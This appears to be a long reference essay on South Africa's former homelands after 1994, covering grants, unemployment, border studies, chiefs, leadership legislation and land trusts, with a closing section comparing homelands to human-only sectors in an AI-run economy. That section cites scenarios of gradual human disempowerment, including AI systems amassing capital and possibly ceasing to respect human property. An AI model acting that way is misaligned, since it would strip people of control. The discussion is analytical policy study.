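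By 1994, holding an election without Buthelezi might have made the fighting in Natal much worse and led many Zulus to reject the result. This danger gave him more influence over the talks than any power he held under KwaZulu's constitution. His office had still mattered, because it had given him a police force and jobs to hand out while he built up Inkatha. Albert Luthuli, also a Zulu chief with a national following, had none of these resources after Pretoria dismissed him.

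Buthelezi wanted a federal system that would leave KwaZulu largely in control of its own affairs, but he did not get it. He agreed to take part about a week before the vote, after a secret deal had placed KwaZulu's land in a trust under the Zulu king.

Elsewhere, some homeland elites prepared for the end by buying state land at very low prices in the last months. According to Evans, Venda's military ruler, Gabriel Ramushwana, presided over the plundering of civil servants' pensions, although he had sided with the ANC. The ballot papers had already been printed when Buthelezi changed his mind and entered the election, so officials had to add Inkatha's name with stickers. Voting began on 26 April, and the homelands ceased to exist at midnight.

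## After 1994: what the vote changed in the former homelands

In April 1994 people in the former homelands voted, most of them for the first time, for the parliament that controlled taxes, labour law and most public spending. The vote should have helped them a great deal if they were poor mainly because they had no say over that money, but less if they were poor mainly because they lived far from any employer. Thirty years later they get much more from the state, but most of the places where they live still have very few jobs.

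Many people have left the former homelands. *Invisible Borders*, a recent study of the old KwaZulu boundary, puts the share of South Africans living in the former homelands at 29.5 per cent, down from 47 per cent in 1991. About 18 million people still live there.

### Pensions, child grants and electricity

The old-age pension is probably the most important payment in many rural homes, though it is only partly a result of the vote. Apartheid governments had paid Africans a fraction of the white pension. The last apartheid government made the rates equal in 1993, a year before the election, when it was already negotiating with the ANC. By 2025 the pension was a little over R2,300 a month for people whose other income was low enough.

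The child support grant began in 1998 at R100 a month for each poor child under seven. Later governments raised the age limit to 18, and by 2025 about 13 million children were receiving R560 a month each. A household with one pensioner and three children could then get about R4,000 a month in grants, somewhat less than a full-time job at the minimum wage would pay.

The rules for social grants are national, so a grandmother in the old Transkei gets the same pension as one in Johannesburg and can go to court if officials refuse it. Homeland governments had depended on yearly transfers from Pretoria.

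The share of South African households using electricity for lighting also rose, from 58 per cent in the 1996 census to about 95 per cent in 2022. The homelands had started with very few connections. Dinkelman found that in rural KwaZulu-Natal communities that got new power lines, women's employment rose by about nine percentage points within five years. Women who no longer had to gather firewood had more time to earn money. So public spending could create some work, though much of it was probably small-scale and informal.

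### Jobs

The vote came as the gold mines were cutting jobs, from around half a million in the late 1980s to fewer than 100,000 by the early 2020s. The new government phased out the subsidies that had brought factories to places like Dimbaza and cut the tariffs that protected them. Many of the factories closed, and the people who lost these badly paid jobs often found no other work.

In early 2025 the official unemployment rate was about 33 per cent nationally. It was about 39 per cent in the Eastern Cape, which includes the old Transkei and Ciskei, and about 20 per cent in the Western Cape, which never contained a homeland. These figures understate the gap between the former homelands and other areas, because the Eastern Cape includes two large cities and the official rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

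A pension can reach any village that has a pay point or a shop with a card machine, but a job needs an employer with a reason to be there. Mudiriza and Edwards (2020), in *The persistence of apartheid regional wage disparities in South Africa*, tested how much of the wage gap between regions comes from access to markets. They used a theory in which firms close to many customers can pay higher wages because they spend less on transport. Using data on 354 regions from 1996 to 2011, they found that access to markets raised wages, but the benefit faded quickly with distance. A rich city therefore does little to raise wages in a former homeland 186 kilometres away, the average distance that themaximin measured.

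Mudiriza and Edwards also found that wages in the former homelands were lower than market access and their other controls could explain. Von Fintel (2018), in *Long-run spatial inequality in South Africa*, seems to find the opposite, with the homelands' wage penalty becoming an advantage once he added his controls. He was asking what might have happened without apartheid. Places that were densely settled early on usually industrialise, and both the big cities and the homelands had dense populations. He concludes that without apartheid-era restrictions the homelands would likely have become high-wage economies themselves.

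That is hard to believe of all of them. The homelands were densely populated partly because governments had crowded people into them, and nobody knows how many people would have stayed in the Transkei if they had been free to move to Durban. But the two results are compatible. Wages in the homelands can be low for their location today, and those locations can also have fewer firms than they would have had under other laws.

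Commuters' distance from work has hardly changed. Subsidised buses still carry people from the former KwaNdebele to Pretoria before dawn. Commuters are now free to move closer to the city, but a family that has a house on a free plot and looks after a pensioner may not be able to afford to.

### Comparing places on either side of the old borders

Former homelands are poorer than the rest of the country, but this alone doesn't show that the homeland policy made them so. Much of the Transkei is far from any port or mine and would probably be fairly poor under any government. To separate the effects of government from those of geography, researchers compare places close together on opposite sides of an old border, a method economists call geographic regression discontinuity. Rainfall, soil and distance from a city change gradually across the border, but the government changed abruptly there.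 If schools suddenly get worse at the border, the government is the likely cause.

themaximin used the border in this way in the master's dissertation, and found that classes were 8 per cent larger five kilometres inside it. A class of 35 on one side would have about 38 pupils on the other, which is a modest difference. The later *Invisible Borders*, whose title echoes the dissertation's, compares schools along the KwaZulu border and finds a bigger one: schooling in the former homeland reduced school completion by 10 per cent in 2021, and the gap was not closing. Neither of these seems to have been through a journal's peer review, so their exact figures deserve some caution.

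The method has a weakness that better data would not remove, because these borders were not drawn at random. In many places they followed the edge of land that white farmers had already taken, which tended to be flatter and better watered. The people on the two sides also differed before there was a homeland. One side might have a few farms with a small school for the workers' children, and the other a crowded reserve. Classes could be larger in the reserve because it had more children, even if both governments had treated them equally well.

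Migration also complicates comparisons across the border. Since 1986 people have been free to leave, and those with more schooling have had the most to gain by going. If the ablest pupils' families moved to Durban, results at the schools they left would fall even if the schools themselves had not got worse. Abel's comparison within a single homeland avoids both problems, but it can't measure the harm of living in a homeland rather than outside one.

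The old homeland border no longer affects voting, passes or pensions, and themaximin calls it "non-existent". But chiefs still have authority inside the former homelands and usually not outside them, and families inside mostly hold land without a title deed. A gap that lasts until 2021 could therefore come from apartheid's schools, the present system of landholding, or both, and a border study measures only their combined effect.

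### Why the ANC kept the chiefs

Many people in the liberation movement had expected chieftaincy to end with apartheid, because chiefs had enforced cattle culls and run the homeland assemblies. The ANC allowed it to survive for several reasons. Chiefs had helped found the ANC in 1912. In 1987, some chiefs who opposed the homelands had formed the Congress of Traditional Leaders of South Africa, which sided with the ANC. The ANC also badly needed to win over chiefs who supported Buthelezi in KwaZulu-Natal, where thousands had died in fighting between its supporters and Inkatha's.

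*'One chief, one vote'*, a study of the transition that draws on a visit to the Northern Province during the 1995 local elections, describes chiefs who had become skilled at combining appeals to tradition with the language of liberation. The 1996 constitution recognised traditional leadership but left Parliament to decide its powers. From 2000 elected municipalities covered the whole country, so a village might have a councillor responsible for its water and a chief who decided who could build a house there.

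de Kadt and Larreguy (2018), in *Agents of the Regime?*, asked whether the ANC got anything in return. They argue that it gave chiefs power and resources, and that chiefs brought it votes. To test this they compared voting on the two sides of the homeland borders, and looked at whether the ANC did better where the chiefs were on its side. This was not true everywhere, since many chiefs in KwaZulu supported Inkatha for years after 1994.

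In an earlier version of the paper, de Kadt and Larreguy estimated that chiefs raised the ANC's share of the vote in the former homelands by 8.2 percentage points. These extra votes made up about 4.5 per cent of the party's total vote and added 2.5 points to its national result. They thought this could decide whether the ANC had enough seats to change the constitution, which normally takes two-thirds of the National Assembly.

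The ballot is secret, so a chief can't easily punish someone for voting the wrong way. But he can let one party hold meetings and make it difficult for another, or tell people that a road will come sooner if the village supports the government. The results fit this explanation, but they have the same problem as the school studies. People inside the border were poorer and more reliant on grants, and may have liked the ANC for reasons unconnected with their chief. Comparing chiefs who were friendly to the ANC with those who were hostile helps, since poverty alone would not make the party do better only where chiefs supported it.

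The ANC's vote fell to about 40 per cent in 2024, and it had to form a coalition. The two-thirds majority is now out of its reach, so it may need the chiefs more. Its leaders courted them even when the party was stronger. Buthelezi and Vale note in *Collisions, collusions and coalescences* that Cyril Ramaphosa visited the Zulu and Xhosa kings in January 2018, after his narrow election as party president.

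### What can be said for traditional authority

Some of the case for chiefs is practical. A chief lives in the area, speaks the local language and can settle a dispute over a goat or a boundary within days, at little cost, while a magistrate's court may be a long bus ride away. A young couple can often get a plot from a headman for a small fee, while a plot in a city costs more than they could save in years. Municipalities in the former homelands are often badly run, so people have some reason to value an authority that can get things done.

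A more theoretical case comes from the American political scientist Richard Sklar, whose idea of "mixed government" Bank and Southall discuss in *Traditional Leaders in South Africa's New Democracy*. Under mixed government, chiefs and an elected state govern the same people in different areas of life. Sklar thought chiefs rarely tried to compete with the state for sovereignty, and that new democracies could make use of chiefs' authority. Southall took this idea seriously even though he had been a severe critic of the Transkei's rulers.

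Baldwin argues in *The Paradox of Traditional Chiefs in Democratic Africa* that unelected chiefs can make elected governments more responsive, although many nationalists at independence regarded chiefs as local despots and expected them to disappear. A chief usually holds office for life and lives among the people who will use a new school, so he has a reason to help a politician get it built. If she is right, voters who follow his advice may be using what he knows about which politicians deliver, which would make the 8.2 points less troubling.

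Baldwin's argument depends on a chief sharing interests with his people. This is plausible for a school, but much less so when a mining company offers the chief a share in a mine on land where other people graze cattle, because he can gain while they lose. *Traditional, Democratic, Accountable?* (2014) looks at how rural South Africans try to influence their leaders. They find ways to act, but they have great trouble holding leaders to account, and leaders can block projects that residents organise for themselves.

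Beall, Mkhize and Vawda (2005), in *Emergent democracy and 'resurgent' tradition*, saw parallels between colonial indirect rule and the plans for giving chiefs a role in local government in KwaZulu-Natal. The largest difference since 1994 is that people under a chief can vote for the parliament that sets his powers and can challenge its laws in court. The history of the 2019 Act shows how far these rights have helped them.

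### The Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Act

In 2003, Parliament passed its first main law on chiefs after apartheid. The law turned the old tribal authorities into "traditional councils" within much the same boundaries. In exchange, it required that 40 per cent of each council's members be elected and a third be women. Many councils never met these conditions. A 2004 law would have given the councils wide powers over communal land, but the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2010.

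The Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Act of 2019 took effect in April 2021, replacing the 2003 law. It allowed for official recognition of leaders among the Khoi and San, the Cape's earliest known inhabitants, whom the earlier law had left out. It also let councils make agreements with companies and other outside bodies. Opponents feared mining deals over land that families had used for generations. Abba Omar (2026), in *Unfinished business of traditional leadership in a democracy*, reports that civil society groups also complained that the Act dropped the rule making a council invalid if it lacked the required elected members and women.

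People who lived under such councils challenged the Act. The applicants were the rural activist Constance Mogale, a federation of land organisations, and two men from communities with valuable minerals. In *Constance Mogale and Others v Speaker of the National Assembly and Others* (2023), the Constitutional Court of South Africa ruled unanimously that Parliament and the provincial legislatures had failed to involve the public properly before passing the Act, and declared the whole Act invalid. According to GroundUp's *Not enough public participation*, the judges said that hearings must give people a meaningful chance to influence Parliament, and that Parliament must take their views into account.

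The judgment was about procedure, so Parliament could pass the same powers again after better hearings. The court suspended its order for 24 months to allow this, and the Act stayed in force. Ministers let the deadline pass. They had a draft bill by October 2023 but did not put it on the list of urgent bills before the 2024 election, and they wrongly believed they could introduce it without first publishing it for comment.

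In May 2025 the Constitutional Court of South Africa gave them until 29 May 2027. It called the minister and his department "lax, misguided and inattentive to the urgency of the matter" and ordered the state to pay the costs. Some of those who had won in 2023 supported the extension "reluctantly". If the Act had lapsed, the appointments made under it since 2021 might have become void, and the Khoi and San would have lost the recognition they had just gained. The winners asked the court to make Parliament report on its progress, but the court refused because it did not want to supervise how Parliament made laws.

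The replacement, Parliament of South Africa's *Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Bill* (2026), came before the National Assembly in April 2026. Royal families or communities choose a leader, and the President or a provincial premier then recognises him. The same officials can withdraw recognition only on listed grounds, a limit the Governor-General did not face under the 1927 Act. The Bill also bans using a council's resources to help any political party, which is aimed at the kind of bargain de Kadt and Larreguy described. The ban won't be easy to enforce when the party in power pays the chiefs' salaries.

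allAfrica's *Cogta Committee Flags Key Issues* lists stronger community participation and a requirement that women make up half of leadership structures among the changes in the draft. The Bill keeps a section on partnerships and agreements with outside bodies. When members of the committee handling it raised land and mineral rights in May, officials replied that those subjects belonged to other ministers. The chairman suggested dealing with them in a separate process, according to a statement from Parliament of South Africa (2026). That is administratively tidy, but land is what most of the conflict between chiefs and residents is about. The committee also sent back its staff's plan for public hearings to be redone, and Parliament of South Africa's *Have Your Say* (2026) invited written comments until 14 August.

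Traditional leadership continues, and some of the names are familiar. In October 2026 the Eastern Cape's house of traditional leaders met in Bhisho and elected Gwazinamba Matanzima as its chair (Feni 2026, *History made in Eastern Cape traditional leadership elections*).

### Who controls the land

The constitution promises secure rights to people whose hold on land is weak because of past racial laws. Parliament has never passed a lasting law to provide them in the former homelands. It relies on a temporary Act of 1996, which it has to renew every year. Under the Act, people generally can't lose informal land rights without their consent.

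Even this stopgap has been useful. At Xolobeni in Pondoland, where the 1960 revolt took place, an Australian company wanted to mine titanium in the dunes. Many residents objected, and in 2018 the High Court ruled that the minister could not grant a mining right without their full and informed consent. *Maqoma's unfinished question* (Maqoma, 2026) places the case in a line of resistance that goes back to the nineteenth-century Xhosa chief Maqoma. Mashona Wetu Dlamini, one of the men who challenged the 2019 Act, sits on the Xolobeni community's council. Under the homeland system, a minister could have taken these people's land, and they would have had little hope of getting a court to stop it.

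In KwaZulu-Natal, much of the former homeland's land belongs to the Ingonyama Trust, which holds nearly 2.8 million hectares, almost a third of the province. KwaZulu's assembly created the trust in one of its last acts, days before the 1994 election, and made the Zulu king the sole trustee. Without the trust, the land would have passed to the new national government. The trust holds the land for the benefit of the communities living there, and a later amendment set up a board to administer it.

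Families on this land traditionally had lasting rights to their homes and fields, which officials recorded in "permission to occupy" certificates. From about 2007 the board began persuading people to sign 40-year leases instead. A family that signed became a tenant on its own homestead. Its rent rose every year, and it could be evicted if it fell behind. Women often could not sign without a male relative.

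A group of residents, a rural women's organisation and a constitutional watchdog took the trust to court. In June 2021 the High Court in Pietermaritzburg ruled that the residential leases were unlawful and that the residents were the land's true owners under customary law. It ordered the trust to refund the rent, which the trust had charged for more than ten years under an elected government. It also told the minister responsible for land to restore the system of certificates, and blamed the minister for failing to protect the residents' rights.

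Control of the trust is still in dispute. Late in 2025 King Misuzulu announced that he was dissolving the board, and the minister, Mzwanele Nyhontso, replied that the king had no power to do so. Nyhontso dissolved the board in March 2026, but within a week a judge ruled that the minister had no power to do so, according to the Sunday Times article *Judge deems land minister’s decision to dissolve Ingonyama Trust board ‘unlawful’* (2026). The board collects millions of rand from mining rights and cellphone masts, and critics say the people living on the land have received none of it. Those residents can vote against the minister's party at the next election, but they do not elect the king or the board.

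## What the case suggests for human-run sectors beside an AI-run economy

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) may eventually do most paid work, including most of the work of managing companies. Governments could then reserve some sectors for humans, so that people still had jobs and some influence over society. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes "human-only" service zones, along with taxes on what AI agents produce. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on AI-controlled robots and other machines, recommends that policymakers consider barring them entirely from some domains. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes using AI's productivity gains to fund guaranteed jobs in socially valuable work, because a basic income alone might leave people without a sense of purpose.

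A reserved sector could have an elected council, a budget and its own rules, and still depend on decisions others made. The homelands were in that position, so their history may help show what such a sector would need. A short search found no one who had made this comparison, so it is this reference's own inference.

### States and markets that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and markets serve people because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers with wages to spend. If AI replaced people in these roles, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people, who would also find it harder to get their way by voting or spending.

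Their main evidence about governments comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income more than on taxes. Such a government can pay for the loyalty of the army and the elite, and needs less co-operation from everyone else. *Position* (2026) predicts the same of governments that live on AI revenue, and so argues for putting a tax on the use of AI models into law before they lose their reason to pass it. Norway is a counterexample. It was a settled democracy before it found oil, which suggests that the effect of such income depends heavily on who holds power when the money arrives.

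People could lose influence without becoming poorer. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. A human-only sector might similarly do good work that people valued, yet have no effect on the economy around it.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes how this could happen to ownership. In one of its scenarios, AI systems manage wealth of their own but respect human property, and both sides keep investing. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose humans start with 99 per cent of all capital, and their capital grows by 2 per cent a year while the AI systems' capital grows by 20 per cent. After forty years, with nothing taken from them,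 humans own more than twice as much as before but only about 13 per cent of the total. Growiec and colleagues warn that the two economies might then come into conflict over land, energy and minerals, and that AI systems might stop respecting human property.

### Carvalho's colonial precedent

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a worst case that he treats as a small but serious risk. He writes that "possibly, the closest precedent" is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He mainly means the loss of people's skills. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed rituals, hunting and political institutions. Many communities could then neither maintain their old way of life nor join the new economy.

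He fears that AI could start a similar decline. A student who learns that a program beats 85 per cent of contestants in coding competitions has less reason to study coding. If many students give up, the next generation of programmers is weaker, companies replace more of them with AI, and children see fewer adults whose skills are worth copying.

The reserves fit this account only in part. African farmers in the Cape quickly took up ploughs and new markets, and they lost land and buyers more than ability. Another part of Carvalho's essay is closer to the homelands, although he does not discuss reserved sectors. He imagines governments exempting AI companies from many laws so that they can grow faster. The old economy keeps its rules on competition, working conditions and the environment, but makes up a shrinking share of the whole. Workers there would keep their legal rights, but fewer and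 fewer people would have jobs those rights covered.

### Four conditions for influence

The history of the homelands suggests this argument:

1. A sector's institutions can decide only what the law and their budget allow.
2. How people in the sector live also depends on who may enter it, where its money comes from, whom its leaders answer to, and what laws the whole country passes.
3. Outsiders who control all of these can block or reverse any decision they dislike.
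4. So a sector's own institutions give its people lasting influence only if those people also control its border, its revenue and the choice of its leaders, and have a vote or veto in the larger polity.

The fourth step is too strong. Few town councils control their own revenue, but their residents are not powerless, because they also vote for the parliament that funds the councils. Lesotho chose its own government and had a recognised border, but it could not set mine wages. A vote in the larger polity therefore seems to matter most, and the other three conditions matter more when that vote is weak or missing.

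Suppose a country's parliament reserves the care of children, the sick and the old for human workers. A Care Council runs the sector and employs a million people at £30,000 a year. A tax on AI firms covers the £30 billion wage bill.

The legal definition of human care would determine what the sector covers. If the law required only that the nurse be human, it would allow a nurse who follows an AI system's instructions minute by minute, or one who supervises forty robots. If a minister could approve exceptions, as the Governor-General could under the 1913 Land Act, the sector could shrink without parliament repealing anything. Hospitals and families would press for exceptions if a human carer cost £200 a day and a robot cost £20. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try harder to get round limits on AI as those limits become more costly, which is one reason they think such limits would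 mostly be stopgaps.

Letting the Care Council define human care would solve this problem, but carers could then keep out a machine that their patients preferred, which could harm the people who need care. The people of the reserves did not face this conflict in the same form, because the rule that stopped whites from buying reserve land protected those who lived there.

The revenue would depend on what parliament taxed. A token tax is a charge on the small units of text or data that AI models process. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, production needs both physical equipment and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, software becomes plentiful and the computers and robots that run it become scarce, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of that equipment. A token tax would help at first but would raise a shrinking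 share of national income, while a tax on computers, robots and other capital would keep bringing in revenue.

Even a well-designed tax would leave the Care Council asking parliament for money, as Transkei's government had to ask Pretoria. Growiec and colleagues prefer giving people shares of capital to giving them cash transfers, because income from shares grows with the economy, while the owners who pay for transfers would lobby to make them grow more slowly. By the same reasoning, a Care Council that owned part of the country's data centres would be safer than one with a yearly grant. The council would have to be barred from selling its stake, or it might give up future income to pay wages in a year when it was short of money.

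Many countries may have no large AI firms to tax. Carvalho expects these countries to lose income tax revenue as people lose their jobs, and to find that revenue hard to replace because US-based AI companies could record their profits in tax havens. A care sector in Portugal might then depend on profits that Portugal could not tax, much as Transkei could not tax the gold mines where its men worked.

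The minister who controls the grant might also appoint the Care Council. Its members would then have good reason to please him, as chiefs had to please the officials who could dismiss them. Carers and patients could elect the council instead, but AI firms might pay for the campaigns of candidates who promised to let in more machines. Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, to protect ordinary citizens' interests against a small elite. Choosing council members this way would make it hard for a company to win them over in advance, though some might know very little about running a hospital.

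The care sector would start out meeting the last condition, because carers and their patients could vote in national elections, unlike people in the homelands. If voting still influenced what the government did, they could use their votes to defend the border and the tax.

### What happens when nobody needs the workers

The mines depended on men from the reserves, so they built a recruiting monopoly, and Malawi's withdrawal of its miners was a serious problem for them. Employers' dependence on workers also allowed strikers in Durban to win at least a small rise. An AI-run economy might not need human workers at all. If carers went on strike, patients would suffer but AI firms would lose nothing, and parliament could end the strike by allowing robots to do the work.

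The removals to places like Dimbaza are therefore a closer parallel than the labour reserve. Most of the people the government sent there had no work to withhold, but they got better housing and some factories after bad publicity abroad. People the economy does not need may likewise have to rely on embarrassing the government, which works only if it cares what others think.

In Wolpe's theory the reserves saved the mines money, so mine-owners had a reason to keep them going. A care sector would instead cost AI firms £30 billion a year. They would have a reason to keep it only if it helped maintain political peace, and they would presumably want to spend as little as possible on that.

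All of this assumes that AI can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Growiec and colleagues also consider a future in which some essential tasks still require people. Workers then move into those tasks, where they are scarce and well paid. If care were one of those tasks, carers could bargain without legal protection, and from a stronger position than the miners had, because employers could not recruit replacements from further away. A law reserving a sector for people matters most where they would otherwise lose their jobs, which is also where they have the least power to defend that law.

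### Why the comparison may be wrong

The best reason to reject the comparison is that conquest and the denial of the vote explain most of what happened in the homelands. White voters drew the boundaries, and the people inside had no say. A care sector that voters set up for themselves would have more in common with a licensed profession or a subsidised farm industry than with a homeland. Farming in rich democracies would look as dependent as a homeland if judged only by its border and revenue, since it produces a tiny share of national income and farmers rely on governments for much of their money. But farmers have kept their subsidies for decades because they vote and organise.

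*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses companies that AI systems run for human owners, relies on the same difference. It expects humans to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and notes that they could ban AI operations in critical sectors. An owner who disliked what the AI was doing could also take the company's assets as dividends and close it down.

South Africa since 1994 gives this objection some support. Millions of people in the former homelands have no employer who wants them, yet they receive pensions and child grants that the government cannot easily take away. These payments would be hard to explain if states looked after only the people they needed. But the government still depends on human taxpayers, soldiers and officials, many of whom have relatives living on grants. South Africa shows that people can vote themselves an income that employers would not pay them, but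 not that this would work in a state that needed hardly any people.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would. They expect elections to continue while politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and even explain what the law is. They also think that using the state to protect people from the economy makes them more dependent on the state. A government that paid every carer's wages would have a powerful threat to use against carers at election time. This is plausible, but it is a forecast, and voters would have years to respond in the meantime. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments have dealt with AI and work, notes that politicians can intervene before stable groups of winners and losers have formed.

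Human voters could also lose their majority. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030 and humans then become a minority of the electorate. South Africa protected a white majority among its voters by making Africans citizens of the homelands. In the scenario nobody loses a vote, but each human vote counts for less because there are so many new voters. A country could prevent this by deciding early that AI systems may not vote.

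Most people own very little capital, so the claim that people own the capital needs qualifying. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. A typical carer therefore has a vote but almost no say as an owner. Even large owners may lose their power. Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that English landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position.

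*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays with a similar worry, instead recommends putting AI in the hands of ordinary people and giving everyone some control in the AI economy. The homelands are evidence for this approach, because their people gained more from a vote in the country that governed the mines and cities than from any powers their own assemblies received. A care sector could still be worth having for the jobs and care it provided, but carers would probably be unwise to accept it in exchange for their share of control over the AI firms.

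If voters do reserve a sector, it matters whether they can reverse that decision later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. By that definition the homelands' people were never permanently disempowered, since South Africa still needed their labour and they had allies outside its borders. Carers in an AI-run economy might have neither advantage, so they would need to secure their vote, their revenue and their right to reopen the arrangement before the economy stopped depending on human work.
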